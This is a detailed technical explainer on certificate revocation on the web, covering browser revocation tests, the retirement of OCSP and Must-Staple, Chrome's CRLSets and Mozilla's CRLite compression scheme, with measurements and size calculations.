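Browsers also missed revocations when nobody was blocking the check. Netcraft's *How certificate revocation (doesn't) work in practice* describes a 2013 case involving the online store of the security company McAfee. On 30 April, RSA, the CA, revoked an intermediate certificate that linked the store's certificate to a key browsers trusted. The store was still using it more than a week later, and Netcraft found no sign that anyone had noticed. Internet Explorer and Opera blocked the site, but Firefox and Chrome accepted it under their default settings. With checks turned on, Chrome on Linux downloaded the CRL, could not read its unusual format and loaded the site anyway. Internet Explorer and Opera might also have accepted the certificate if they had an old copy of the list, which could remain valid for up to six months.

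Liu and colleagues tested browsers more systematically in 2015. Their 74 internet-wide scans had shown that CAs had revoked just under 1% of the certificates that servers were still presenting. To see how browsers handle revoked certificates, the researchers built 244 test cases, each with its own web server and certificates. They varied the length of the certificate chain, which certificate was revoked, and whether its status was available through a CRL, OCSP or both. In some cases they made the status unavailable, for example by having the status server return an error or not reply.

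A script then tried to fetch a file from each test server. If the fetch succeeded, the browser had accepted the certificates. The tests covered 30 combinations of browser and operating system. The table shows how browsers treated the website's own certificate when it was not an EV certificate and the chain included an intermediate.

| Browser tested in 2015 | Checked the website's certificate? | If the status was unavailable |
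|---|---|---|
| Chrome 44 (desktop) | No | Accepted |
| Firefox 40 (desktop) | Only through OCSP | Accepted |
| Opera 31 | Yes | Accepted |
| Safari 6–8 (desktop) | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 7–9 | Yes | Accepted |
| Internet Explorer 10 | Yes | Asked the user |
| Internet Explorer 11 | Yes | Refused |
| Tested browsers on iOS, Android and Windows Phone | No | Accepted |

No browser passed every test. Internet Explorer 11 was the strictest, but it still accepted some chains when a CA certificate's status was unavailable. Chrome, Safari, Internet Explorer and the newer version of Opera accepted certificates when the OCSP response was "unknown". Chrome checked EV certificates more thoroughly than other certificates.

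None of the tested mobile browsers checked whether any certificate had been revoked, even an Extended Validation (EV) one. Liu and colleagues ran most of the mobile tests on simulators and could not test Firefox for Android. They believed that browser makers skipped the checks to save users' bandwidth. They also described a deadlock in which website administrators saw little reason to revoke certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers saw little reason to check because administrators rarely requested it.

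These results are old, and some had changed by March 2022. In tests by Huston and João Damas, browsers on iPhones checked certificates through OCSP, while Chrome on Android and Windows did not. They also used an online advertisement to send browsers to a website whose certificate they had asked the CA to revoke immediately after issue. Of the 16.5 million clients that began to connect over five days, 79% received the page. Huston and Damas counted the other 21% as having checked the certificate, which was close to the combined market share of Apple devices and Firefox. Some of those connections may have failed for other reasons, so the true share could be lower. In 2025, Mozilla switched desktop Firefox to a compressed set of revocations stored on the user's own computer.

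## Why was OCSP retired, and why did stapling not save it?

When a browser asked a CA whether a certificate had been revoked, the query revealed to the CA which site the user was visiting. Let's Encrypt gave this privacy problem as its main reason for closing its OCSP service in August 2025. Stapling, in which the website fetches the CA's answer and passes it on to visitors, had already solved the problem for sites that used it. A stricter version, Must-Staple, also made a stolen key much harder to use, but very few sites adopted it, and Let's Encrypt dropped it together with OCSP.

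### What does an OCSP query disclose?

An OCSP query sends a certificate's serial number from the visitor's network address to the CA that issued the certificate, which can match the number to a domain name. If someone opens an addiction clinic's website, the clinic's CA learns the site, the time and an address that may identify a household. Josh Aas, executive director of Let's Encrypt, wrote in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life* that his organisation did not keep this information. He warned that a CA could still retain it by accident, or that the law could compel a CA to collect it. *SC-63*, the background document for the CA/Browser Forum's 2023 ballot on OCSP, mentions leaked logs and subpoenas as ways the information could get out.

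The content delivery networks that answer queries on behalf of CAs receive the same information. Taejoong Chung, who has studied OCSP for years, wrote in a comment on APNIC's 2026 article that five providers deliver the revocation data for about 70% of certificates.

The Greek certificate authority HARICA points out in its *Important Notice* that standard OCSP requests are unencrypted. A hotel network or an internet provider can therefore also read the serial number and look it up in the public logs of new certificates to identify the site. These observers can often identify the site from the user's connection to it anyway, so OCSP probably revealed more to CAs than to network observers.

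The CA does not see every visit this way, because a browser that has saved an answer doesn't need to ask again until the answer expires. Some hosting companies also put many customers' domains in one certificate, so the serial number shows only that the user visited one of them.

### Heavy load and slow answers

Let's Encrypt's OCSP service handled about 340 billion requests a month at its peak in early 2025. Aas put the rate at more than 140,000 requests a second. The content delivery network Akamai, which donated its services for ten years, answered most of these requests from saved copies, but 15,000 a second still reached Let's Encrypt's servers. Chrome, the most widely used browser, contributed little to this load because it had stopped routine OCSP checks in 2012. Huston suggested that Let's Encrypt might have abandoned OCSP years earlier if Chrome had also sent queries.

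The CA must also sign each new OCSP response. Google Trust Services' *April 2025* (2025), a notice from Google's CA, reports that this signing uses much of a CA's signing capacity and can slow the issue of new certificates during a mass revocation, which is when owners most need replacements.

A slow status service can also delay users who have nothing to do with a revoked certificate. Macs use OCSP to check app developers' certificates, which Apple can revoke to stop known malware from running. On 12 November 2020, Apple released macOS Big Sur, and the downloads overwhelmed its content delivery network. Daring Fireball's *MacOS Big Sur Launch Overwhelmed Apple's CDN* (2020) quotes reports that apps took minutes to open, including on Macs running older versions of macOS.

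The Macs were supposed to soft-fail, and they did open apps normally when they had no internet connection. But they kept waiting when they could reach Apple's server and it did not respond properly. SentinelOne's *What Happened to My Mac?* describes the server as slow rather than offline. The developer Jeff Johnson, quoted in *Apple Server Outage Makes Mac Apps Hang on Launch* (2020), found that blocking the connection to Apple's OCSP server, which disabled the revocation check, fixed the problem. Soft-fail avoids this kind of outage only if the software stops waiting after a short time, as Firefox did after one second.

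Apple responded four days later. The Eclectic Light Company's *Will Apple honour its promises on OCSP certificate checks?* (2021) quotes its statement that it had stopped logging the network addresses these checks came from and would remove any it had collected. Apple had evidently been keeping the kind of record that Aas later warned about. Apple also promised an encrypted protocol, better protection against server failure and a way for users to opt out.

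### How stapling works

OCSP stapling makes the website's server responsible for obtaining the CA's answer:

1. The server sends the CA an OCSP query about its own certificate.
2. The CA returns a signed, dated answer, and the server saves it.
3. A browser connects and indicates in its opening message that it would like a status answer.
4. The server sends its certificate with the saved answer attached.
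5. The browser verifies the CA's signature on the answer and checks the dates, without contacting the CA.
6. The server fetches a new answer before the old one expires.

The browser doesn't have to trust the server about the status, since the server cannot change the answer without invalidating the CA's signature.

| | Browser asks the CA | Server staples the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | An extra request during the connection | None, if the server already has an answer |
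| Privacy | The CA learns the visitor's address and the site | The CA sees only the server's request |
| Load on the CA | Requests from every visitor's browser | Occasional requests from each server |
| No answer arrives | Most browsers accept the certificate | Most browsers accept the certificate |

Stapling therefore fixed the delay and the loss of privacy, but not soft-fail. It also usually covered only the website's own certificate. *Is the Web Ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (Chung, Lok and colleagues, 2018) noted that an extension for stapling answers about the CA certificates in the chain had not been widely adopted.

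Ordinary stapling became fairly common. Chung and colleagues found it on about 35% of popular domains whose certificates supported OCSP. Hosting companies could spread it quickly. The number of stapling domains on certificates shared by Cloudflare's customers rose from 11,675 to 78,907 in four weeks in 2017.

### Why optional stapling does not stop a thief

The thief in the café, who has the bank's old private key, can send the revoked certificate without a staple. Most genuine sites did not staple in 2018, so a missing staple did not suggest an attack. If the browser then queries the CA directly, the thief can block the query as before.

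If a browser is stricter, the thief can instead staple a saved "good" answer, which usually works for at most about a week after the revocation. Anyone can request an OCSP answer, so the thief can fetch a new one every day until the CA records the revocation.

In the 2018 study, OCSP answers were typically valid for a week, but 2% of responders, the servers that answer OCSP queries, gave answers valid for more than a month. The longest validity period was 1,251 days, although the CA/Browser Forum's limit is ten days. Another 9% of responders left out the expiry time, so a client could technically treat a saved answer as valid forever.

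### The Must-Staple repair

Must-Staple, standardised in October 2015, closes the easier route. A site's owner asks the CA to put a mark in the certificate that requires browsers to refuse it unless a valid status answer comes with it. The CA's signature covers the mark, so the thief cannot remove it. Browsers then hard-fail, but only for sites whose owners have requested the mark.

Blocking the CA no longer helps the thief in the café, because the browser expects the answer from the server. The browser refuses the connection if the thief sends no staple or sends the CA's current answer, "revoked". An old "good" answer still works, but only until it expires. *OCSP Stapling in the Wild* (2017), a conference talk, described this period as the short time in which an attacker can use a compromised Must-Staple certificate. Without Must-Staple, the thief could use the certificate until its expiry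 date, which in 2015 could be more than three years away.

Huston nevertheless questions the purpose of stapling. He argues that a "good" response from the CA adds nothing to the certificate, and that a server that receives a "revoked" response should close the connection itself rather than send visitors proof that they should not trust it.

This argument is persuasive for an honest server whose owner knows about the revocation, because the owner would normally install a new certificate and stop using the old one. But an honest owner may not notice a revocation, as happened with McAfee's store in 2013. Stapling could then help, because the server might automatically attach the "revoked" answer and alert visitors' browsers. The result still depends on how the browser responds. Huston reports that Safari and Firefox rejected a revoked certificate in his stapling test, while Chrome accepted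 it.

The thief runs a separate server and has no reason to close the connection or send a "revoked" answer. Must-Staple works against the thief by requiring a recent "good" answer, which the thief cannot get once the CA has revoked the certificate. In this case, the "good" answer adds evidence that the CA still vouched for the certificate within the past week or so. Huston accepts that Must-Staple frustrates an attacker. His objection has more force against optional stapling, since a thief can leave the staple out.

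His broader view that revocation checks only provide a more recent date is still partly right. A Must-Staple certificate whose OCSP responses are valid for seven days behaves much like a certificate that expires after seven days unless the CA renews it. Let's Encrypt now offers six-day certificates, which set a similar limit without a separate OCSP response.

### Why did Must-Staple stay rare?

In April 2018, Chung and colleagues found the Must-Staple mark in only 29,709 of 112.8 million valid certificates. Let's Encrypt, which had supported the mark since May 2016, had issued 97% of the marked certificates. Only 100 certificates from the million most popular sites had it. The researchers then tested whether CAs, browsers and web servers were ready for Must-Staple.

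They first tested the CAs' responders, because a server that cannot get a response from them eventually has nothing to staple. From 25 April to 4 September 2018, they queried 536 responders about 14,634 certificates every hour from six locations around the world. The average failure rate ranged from 2.2% for requests from Virginia to 5.7% for requests from São Paulo. Almost 37% of responders had at least one outage visible from at least one location, and most outages lasted a few hours.

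When Comodo's responders failed for two hours on 25 April, clients in Oregon, Sydney and Seoul could not check whether the certificates of about 163,000 popular domains had been revoked. The responder for a certificate of the US bank Wells Fargo returned errors to clients in São Paulo for months. A few responders were reachable but sent useless answers, such as the single character "0" or a page of JavaScript.

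Chung and colleagues did not consider these outages a barrier to Must-Staple. A server with a response valid for a week could keep using it through an outage of several hours, if it didn't wait until the last moment to renew it. Akamai's logs support their view. Over about 60 hours, Akamai servers at two busy locations contacted around 20 responders and recorded no failed requests.

Korzhitskii's later measurements support the same conclusion. In 2020, he encountered at least one timeout for 14% of the revoked certificates from CAs other than Let's Encrypt, but for only 0.07% of those from Let's Encrypt. Across all CAs, 0.04% of his requests timed out. Most Must-Staple users relied on Let's Encrypt, so they were using one of the more dependable services.

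Web server software was a more serious problem. Chung and colleagues tested Apache and Nginx, two of the most widely used programs, with a responder they controlled. Neither program stapled unless the administrator turned it on, and neither fetched an answer before the first visitor arrived:

| Test in 2018 | Apache 2.4.18 | Nginx 1.13.12 |
|---|---|---|
| First visitor after a start | Had to wait for the answer | Received no staple |
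| Saved answer expires | Kept sending it | Fetched a new one |
| Responder fails during renewal | Discarded the old answer, even if still valid | Kept the old answer until it expired |

Each of these faults except the wait could make a browser that enforced Must-Staple refuse a legitimate site. Apache's error handling was especially harmful because it turned a brief CA outage into an immediate website outage. Users had reported Nginx's missing first staple more than three years earlier. A reader's comment on APNIC's *Is the web ready for OCSP Must-Staple?* (2019) adds that Nginx also lost its saved answers whenever its settings were reloaded.

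A site owner could avoid the trouble by removing the Must-Staple mark. Responding to a problem report in the issue tracker for CSS, the web's styling language, Linss (2018) wrote that he had turned off Must-Staple and the site should be working again.

Owners who accepted these risks protected only some of their visitors. Chung and colleagues set up a site with a Must-Staple certificate but no staple, and visited it with 16 combinations of browser and operating system. All 16 asked for a staple, but only Firefox on Windows, macOS, Linux and Android refused the certificate. The other browsers accepted it without sending their own query to the CA.

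Chrome's developers considered supporting Must-Staple. In *Feature request*, a Chromium mailing list discussion, one of them wrote that it was not on the roadmap because their experience and user data showed it was "not quite ready for prime time". Another participant asked whether the data were public. Site owners gained little from supporting Must-Staple while Chrome ignored it.

The owner also carried most of the risk. Security researcher Scott Helme says that owners did not want their sites' availability to depend on a responder they did not control. If the staple was missing, Firefox users could not reach the site, and the owner immediately lost visitors. The benefit came only if someone stole the key, the owner had the certificate revoked and the thief then attacked a Firefox user. After Heartbleed, most owners had not revoked certificates whose keys might already have been stolen,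 so it is unsurprising that few risked outages to make a future revocation work.

### How CAs retired OCSP

By 2023, several browser makers no longer used OCSP by default or wanted to replace it with methods that kept users' browsing private. In July, the CA/Browser Forum made OCSP optional through a ballot that Google's Chrome team proposed and Microsoft and the CA Sectigo endorsed. During the earlier discussion, Thayer (2023), in *Discussion Period Begins*, warned that the volume of OCSP traffic showed that many clients still relied on the protocol, even if it was unreliable.

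Even after the ballot, Let's Encrypt still had to provide OCSP to satisfy Microsoft's root programme. Each browser or operating system maker runs such a programme to set the conditions for including a CA's keys in its products. In July 2024, Let's Encrypt announced in *Intent to End OCSP Service* that it would set an end date once Microsoft removed the requirement. It reassured users that most software using OCSP would keep working if it could not get an answer. This soft-fail behaviour, which had made OCSP ineffective against many attackers, also made the service easier to switch off.

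A few months later, in October, Sokol (2024) told the Forum in *Microsoft Face to Face Presentation* that Microsoft would let CAs provide OCSP, CRLs or both, with a planned start date of 1 November. CRLs for website certificates without an OCSP address were to stay below 10 MB, so that Windows users would still be protected in a mass revocation.

In December, Aas (2024), in *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, published the timetable:

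- On 30 January 2025, Let's Encrypt stopped issuing Must-Staple certificates to accounts that had not used them before.
- On 7 May, it stopped issuing them to anyone and removed OCSP addresses from all new certificates, as Let's Encrypt's *Removing OCSP URLs from Certificates* (2025) confirmed.
- On 6 August, it turned off its responders.

The three-month gap before the shutdown matched the 90-day life of Let's Encrypt certificates. By 6 August, all those containing an OCSP address had expired, so no valid certificate pointed to the closed service.

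Some hosting companies also withdrew support. WordPress VIP's *Ending OCSP stapling support* (2025) announced that from 27 June 2025 the company would stop stapling and reject any customer's certificate that contained the Must-Staple mark. A site hosted there could no longer use Must-Staple even if another CA was willing to issue the certificate.

Other CAs have moved more slowly. Google Trust Services originally planned to remove OCSP addresses from most of its certificates in the second half of 2025. After some users asked for more time, it postponed the end of support to 1 May 2026 (*October 2025*, 2025). Its status page still listed an OCSP service on 4 December 2026, possibly for the certificates that the original plan left out.

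HARICA announced that it would leave OCSP addresses out of new website certificates by default from 2 March 2026, and expected to shut down its OCSP service by 4 May 2027. The change led to a mass revocation because HARICA removed the addresses on 27 March but forgot to update its policy document, which still required them. Google's Chrome team pointed out the inconsistency on 17 July, according to HARICA's incident report (HARICA, 2026). HARICA put the addresses back a few days later and told subscribers in a notice (HARICA, 2026) to replace the affected certificates before it revoked them on 25 July.

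HARICA said removing the addresses had followed good industry practice, and the Forum's rules allowed it. HARICA still had to revoke nearly four months' worth of certificates because they did not match its own written policy. No key had leaked, and the missing address was for a service that HARICA planned to close. Subscribers who used its automated renewal system did not have to replace their certificates by hand.

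DigiCert still runs OCSP. In June, DigiCert (2026) announced that certificates issued from 15 September would point to partial CRLs of at most about 9.5 MB, and that its OCSP service would not change. That size is just under Microsoft's limit for CAs that stop including OCSP addresses, so the change would make dropping those addresses easier, though DigiCert has not announced a plan to do so. GlobalSign was also still running OCSP in spring 2026, when its *OCSP Request Errors* (2026) reported problems at one of its content delivery networks. Even Microsoft's CA planned to move its OCSP service to new infrastructure by March 2026 rather than close it.

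Outside the public web, OCSP is still expanding. In December 2025, AWS extended its managed OCSP service for private CAs to its China and US government regions (AWS, 2025). Companies use private CAs for internal services and devices. Privacy matters less there because the company running the CA often also runs the software that sends the queries.

### The users who lost a working hard-fail

Some site owners had made Must-Staple work and did not want to give it up. In *Plea to extend Let's Encrypt support to OCSP*, a 2025 thread on Let's Encrypt's forum, one user said he had spent time setting up stapling correctly and now had to undo it. He thought administrators who had set it up badly should deal with their own problems. He also found Let's Encrypt's privacy argument weak because Let's Encrypt did not collect visitors' data.

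He could have gone further on privacy. When a server staples its answers, visitors' browsers don't need to contact the CA, and Must-Staple tells them not to. Privacy, Aas's main reason for ending OCSP, therefore did not apply to these sites. The case for ending Must-Staple rested on other reasons Aas gave, which were the cost of the service, the lack of browser support and the risk of outages from server software. Those are good reasons for a non-profit CA to stop maintaining a feature that hardly anyone uses, but owners whose servers stapled reliably still lost a real hard-fail check for their Firefox visitors.

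Other forum members replied that he could switch to another CA, and that very short-lived certificates were the better long-term solution. He answered that he could not renew certificates every few days because changes to his domain records sometimes took two weeks to reach all his name servers. The others considered this a fault in his setup. He also objected that browsers would have to download gigabytes of revocation lists, but one reply pointed out that he had overlooked the compressed sets Mozilla had developed.

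His objection about other software was stronger. Certificates also protect email and many other services, whose programs do not receive the revocation data that browser makers prepare for their own browsers. Without OCSP, those programs have to download and search CRLs themselves or skip the check. Let's Encrypt acknowledged in its 2024 notice that the change might affect some non-browser software, and it advised people who used its certificates for connections such as virtual private networks to make sure their software would still work with certificates that had no OCSP address.

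## How can a browser check every revocation without asking anyone?

A browser maker can download the CAs' revocation lists itself and send the revocations to its users in advance. The browser then checks each certificate on the user's own computer. No CA learns which sites the user visits, pages don't wait for an answer, and the thief in the café has no query to block. But the full lists come to hundreds of megabytes, which is too much to send to every user. Google therefore sends Chrome users only a small selection of revocations, called a CRLSet. Mozilla's CRLite system compresses nearly all of them for Firefox.

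### Chrome's selected list

Before 2012, browser makers responded to major incidents by releasing a software update, which took effect only when the user restarted the browser. In April 2011, Chris Bailey and Kirk Hall of the CA AffirmTrust suggested sending browsers a list of revocations instead. When Langley announced Chrome's version on ImperialViolet, he invited CAs to contribute their CRLs. Google's crawler had to be able to download them, and Google preferred lists that covered EV certificates or gave a reason for each revocation. Most revocations were administrative, for example because a site had replaced a certificate without any sign of a stolen key, and Google could leave those out if it could identify them.

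Langley acknowledged on ImperialViolet (2014) that CAs mostly did not sort their revocations this way. He defended CRLSets as a way to respond quickly to incidents such as the DigiNotar breach, but said they were incomplete and too small to hold large numbers of revocations.

Google widened the selection in 2024. *Q2 2024 Summary from Chrome Security* (Taylor, 2024) announced that Chrome should now block, within 24 to 48 hours, any certificate revoked for "key compromise". In an October presentation, the Chrome Root Program (2024) added the reason "privilege withdrawn", which CAs use when a certificate's owner has broken the rules. The Chromium Projects' *CRLSets*, Chrome's current description of the lists, says they are mainly for emergencies and also contain "some number" of other revocations. It gives no total, and Google does not publish how it selects revocations.

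An outside count found that CRLSets covered 0.35% of all revocations in 2015. Later outside counts come from Larisch, Choffnes and colleagues (2017), who designed CRLite; Schanck and Mozilla; and Huston's APNIC article.

| Date | Revocations in the CRLSet | Share of all known revocations | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | 14,436 | 0.11% | Larisch and colleagues |
| October 2024 | 28,669 | 0.33% | Schanck |
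| August 2025 | about 35,000 | about 1% | Mozilla |
| April 2026 | 1,081 | not reported | APNIC |

The last figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Huston got it from a public tool that Chrome's page still recommends, but he was not sure that the tool's output matched the list inside Chrome. Google may have removed about 97% of the entries in eight months, or the tool may have returned an incomplete list. Removing that many would conflict with the policy of blocking every key-compromise revocation, since Schanck found 28,575 of those in October 2024. Until someone repeats Huston's count, it is weak evidence that Chrome's coverage has fallen sharply.

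Schanck's number is also very close to the 28,669 entries in that day's CRLSet, so the CRLSet probably consisted almost entirely of key-compromise revocations. A list with 0.33% of revocations could therefore protect users well if CAs labelled every stolen key correctly.

### Can reason codes identify the dangerous revocations?

In its 2025 article, Mozilla argued that nobody can reliably separate security revocations from administrative ones. About half of all revocations give no reason, and the reason codes that CAs use are often ambiguous. Some owners may also prefer not to disclose a security problem. If a certificate were revoked because its key was stolen, but no reason was given, Chrome's selection would omit it unless Google added it separately. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

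Mozilla has nevertheless tried to make the reason codes more useful. In the CA/Browser Forum's *Minutes of the F2F 66 Meeting in Warsaw, Poland* (2025), Ben Wilson of Mozilla proposed fewer codes with clearer meanings. A browser could then block a site after a key compromise, but let users click past a warning after an administrative revocation. Dimitris Zacharopoulos of HARICA doubted that certificate owners understood the codes, and thought that someone given a list of codes without explanations probably chose at random. Another member objected to the distinction, arguing that a browser should reject a revoked certificate whatever the reason.

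The CA/Browser Forum's *2026-03-11 Minutes of the Forum F2F Meeting 67* (2026) show that Mozilla was still working on the proposal and that Zacharopoulos asked for a more concrete definition of a security revocation. Chrome's method depends on that definition. This dependence may also explain why Chrome accepted Huston's revoked test certificate. He did not report which reason he gave for the revocation, and most reasons would not have put the certificate on Chrome's list.

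Better labels would not solve Chrome's problem with mass revocations. Taylor said CRLSets were unsuitable for these because of their maximum size. The 19,384 Cloudflare certificates revoked in one day after Heartbleed would have filled two-thirds of the October 2024 list.

### Why it helps to know every certificate

CRLite avoids the selection by storing the complete set of revocations in a much smaller form. It builds on the Bloom filter, a row of bits that all start at 0. To add a revoked certificate, a program feeds its issuer and serial number into several hash functions, each of which produces a position in the row, and changes the bits at those positions to 1. To look up a certificate, the browser computes its positions the same way. If any of those bits is 0, the certificate is not in the set. If all of them are 1, it probably is, but adding other certificates may have changed those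 bits, in which case the match is a false positive.

A Bloom filter never misses a certificate added to it, but a false positive would make the browser block a genuine site. A larger filter produces fewer false positives but doesn't eliminate them.

Larisch and colleagues realised that a browser needs correct answers only for certificates that exist. Certificate Transparency logs, where CAs publicly record new certificates, list nearly all of these. Whoever builds the filter can therefore test it on every valid certificate in the logs, find the ones it would wrongly block, and store corrections.

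The builder also needs to know about every revocation. Mozilla's first version of CRLite missed many because some CAs, including Let's Encrypt, reported them only through OCSP. CRLs have been mandatory since 2024, and Mozilla now requires CAs to disclose theirs in a database that browser makers share.

### The filter cascade of 2017

The original CRLite stored its corrections in further Bloom filters, each smaller than the one before. Suppose that there are one million certificates, of which 10,000 are revoked. With the settings that Larisch and colleagues recommend, the expected numbers are:

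1. The first filter stores the 10,000 revoked certificates. About 7,070 of the 990,000 valid ones also match it by accident.
2. The second filter stores those 7,070 false positives. It is a cruder filter with a 50% error rate, so about 5,000 of the revoked certificates match it too.
3. The third filter stores these 5,000 revoked certificates. About 3,540 of the 7,070 valid ones match it.
4. Each further filter stores the accidental matches from the one before, until none remain.

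The browser checks the certificate against each filter in order and stops at the first one it does not match. The certificate is valid if that filter is odd-numbered and revoked if it is even-numbered. A certificate that matches every filter is revoked if the total number of filters is odd and valid if it is even. Most valid certificates do not match the first filter, so the browser can usually stop there.

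For *n* certificates and *r* revocations, the cascade takes about 1.44 *r* log₂(*n*/*r*) + 4.2 *r* bits, according to the 2017 paper, or 17 kB in this example. A CRLSet, which used 110 bits per revocation at the time, would need about 138 kB.

In the researchers' prototype, the filters for 30 million certificates took up 10 MB, with daily updates of 580 kB. Mozilla began building its own system soon afterwards, but the web kept growing. Schanck reports that by mid-2024 the average filter cascade was about 18 MB, and a user would have had to download about 26 MB every ten days. Mozilla turned the system on for its test versions and 1% of ordinary users, but judged the downloads too large to turn it on for everyone.

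### How a clubcard works

Schanck replaced the cascade with a structure that he calls a clubcard. It needs only two levels, an approximate filter and an exact one, following a design that Mike Hamburg presented in 2022. Both levels are tables of bits that the builder fills by solving equations. For the same million certificates, the procedure is:

1. A hash function assigns each certificate a set of rows in the first table, which has six columns here.
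2. The builder chooses the bits so that, for every revoked certificate, the bits in its rows add up to an even number in all six columns.
3. A valid certificate has an even sum in any one column about half the time. It therefore passes all six with a probability of 1 in 2⁶, or 1 in 64, and about 15,500 valid certificates do.
4. The builder makes a second table, with one column, for these 15,500 valid certificates and the 10,000 revoked ones. The sum is even for each revoked certificate and odd for each valid one.

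A certificate counts as revoked only if it passes both levels. The second level is correct for all known certificates because the builder includes an equation for every certificate that can reach it. If the builder cannot satisfy a certificate's equation, it records the certificate as an exception.

The first table needs about 60,000 bits (10,000 × 6) and the second about 25,500. With 2% spare space to make the equations solvable, the total is 10.9 kB. Schanck built clubcards for 100 random examples of this size, and they averaged 11.1 kB. The structure is called a ribbon filter because each certificate's rows lie within a narrow band, which makes the equations quick to solve.

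For the real web, Schanck's builder divides the certificates by issuer, chooses the number of columns for each issuer, and joins the results into one file. Creating the file and testing every known certificate against it takes about five minutes on a powerful workstation. Firefox takes around 10 microseconds to look up a certificate in one clubcard.

### How small can the file be?

Information theory sets a minimum size. If any *r* of *n* certificates could be the revoked ones, the file must distinguish between all the possible choices. That takes approximately *n* × *H*(*r*/*n*) bits, where *H* is the binary entropy function:

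*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

*H*(*p*) is the average number of bits needed to record a yes-or-no fact that is true with probability *p*. It peaks at 1 when *p* is one half and falls to 0 when the fact is certain. Revocation is rare, so most certificates' revocation status is easy to guess and takes little space to record.

On 31 October 2024, Mozilla's system knew of 903 million unexpired certificates, of which 8.7 million were revoked:

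- The revoked share *r*/*n* was 8.7 ÷ 903, or 0.00963.
- *H*(0.00963) is about 0.0784 bits per certificate.
- 903 million × 0.0784 bits is about 70.8 million bits, or 8.85 MB.

Yet the clubcard for that day was only 7.0 MB. It could be smaller than the calculated minimum because the calculation treats every certificate as equally likely to be revoked, while some issuers revoke far more than others. In the example with 10,000 revocations, suppose two issuers have half a million certificates each, and one accounts for 9,900 of the revocations. Encoding the issuers separately lowers the minimum from 10.1 kB to 8.9 kB, because the other issuer's certificates are almost all valid and take up hardly any space.

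| 31 October 2024 | Size |
|---|---|
| Bloom filter cascade | 15.1 MB |
| Minimum without dividing the certificates | 8.85 MB |
| Clubcard divided by issuer | 7.0 MB |
| Minimum when divided by issuer | 6.31 MB |
| Minimum when divided by issuer and hour of expiry | 5.17 MB |

The real file was about 11% larger than the minimum for its method. It used 6.4 bits per revocation, compared with about 150 in the CRLSet from two weeks earlier. Also grouping certificates by hour of expiry could save more space, but describing so many small groups would use some of that space.

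Schanck also calculated how much data clubcards would use for a selection like Chrome's. A file with only the key-compromise revocations would be 85 kB, and with daily updates a user would download an average of 4.8 kB a day. Google could therefore send the same selection using far less data, or send many more revocations using the same amount.

### CRLite in Firefox

Firefox downloads a full file occasionally and smaller updates in between, each a clubcard of new revocations. In Schanck's tests, the six-hour updates averaged 26.8 kB with a form of compression that Firefox did not yet support. Users actually downloaded about 54 kB each time. Less frequent updates save data but leave the browser with older information. Schanck estimated the trade-off for a full file of 7.72 MB and the smaller updates:

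| Full file every | Updates every | Average download per day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 6 hours | 493 kB |
| 45 days | 12 hours | 279 kB |
| 90 days | 24 hours | 193 kB |
| 180 days | 48 hours | 150 kB |

For general release, Mozilla chose a new full file every 45 days and updates every 12 hours. The Mozilla article reports an actual average download of 300 kB a day in August 2025, when the full file was about 4 MB and the number of revoked certificates had fallen to about four million. Shorter certificate lifetimes should reduce the download further, because revocations are removed from the files when certificates expire.

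Most of the performance data comes from Firefox Nightly, a daily test version. CRLite handled about 93% of Nightly users' revocation checks. In another 5%, the files on the user's computer did not cover the certificate, and in the remaining 2% the user had no files. CRLite reduced the share of checks in which Firefox had to query a CA during the connection from 17% to 2%.

Avoiding those queries made connections faster. In an experiment with Firefox 130, CRLite reduced the mean time to set up an encrypted connection from 172.4 to 143.4 milliseconds, about 17%. During the later general release, the median fell from 56.4 to 39.9 milliseconds as CRLite's share of checks rose from zero to 80%. The second comparison is less controlled because other things may have changed during the release.

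*Mozilla Fixes Certificate Revocation Checking* (Ristić, 2025) describes trials of CRLite in Firefox 135 and 136 before its desktop release in version 137, on 1 April 2025. Mozilla's *Fast, private and secure (pick three)* dates "production usage" to version 142, that August. Both dates make sense, because Firefox still used OCSP alongside CRLite in between. Android followed in version 145, according to Mozilla's *Enable CRLite on mobile*. Android phones get their files from a "priority channel". The announcement does not explain the term, but it may mean that phones receive a smaller selection than desktop computers.

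### Does Firefox still use OCSP?

A table in Huston's April 2026 article shows that Firefox checks certificates through OCSP. But Mozilla said in August 2025 that Firefox 142 would stop doing so for domain-validated certificates, the common kind for which the CA checks only control of the domain. Mozilla controls the software, so its statement is the better guide. The statement doesn't rule out OCSP for certificates that also name an organisation, so Huston's table may still be right about those.

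Huston's table probably repeats older results. The article's sample OCSP response is from 2022, and his new test certificate had no OCSP address for Firefox to query. Mozilla's *CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* also describes OCSP as a fallback, but its account of CRLite dates from early 2019, before any of these releases.

A discussion on Mozilla's bug tracker, *Implement a CRLite based revocation mechanism*, may explain why Firefox 148 accepted Huston's certificate 48 hours after he revoked it. In May 2025, a user reported that a new installation of Firefox 138 accepted a certificate that Let's Encrypt had revoked nine days earlier. He had waited five minutes after starting the browser, restarted it and waited again. A Mozilla engineer replied that Firefox looks for new files only when the computer is idle, so it had probably not downloaded any. Once the files arrived, Firefox rejected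 the certificate.

The same thing could have happened to Huston, who did not say whether his browser had current files. His certificate was old enough for CRLite to cover it by then. He concluded that browsers now store only a selection of revocations, which is true of Chrome but not of CRLite on desktop computers.

The case also shows that Firefox still soft-fails, accepting a certificate when it has no revocation data. Larisch and colleagues had hoped that complete information would let browsers refuse any certificate whose status they could not establish. An attacker in a café can no longer exploit soft-failing just by blocking a query, but someone with a new or rarely updated installation remains exposed.

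### What would a mass revocation do to CRLite?

CRLite has no fixed limit like Chrome's, but a mass revocation can make its files much larger. Schanck considers an issuer with 180 million certificates, similar to one of Let's Encrypt's. He multiplies the theoretical minimum by 1.13 to allow for the clubcard's overhead. If 0.1% of the certificates are revoked, the issuer adds 0.29 MB to the file:

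1.13 × 180 million × *H*(0.001) ÷ 8 ≈ 0.29 million bytes

If the issuer suddenly revokes half of them, *H* rises to 1 and the issuer's share of the file grows to 25.4 MB. That is more than six times the size of the whole file Mozilla was sending in August 2025, and every user would need the new data at about the same time.

Revoking half of the certificates is the worst case because each one's status is then as hard to guess as a coin toss. Recording that all 180 million were revoked would take almost no space, since one note could cover the entire issuer.

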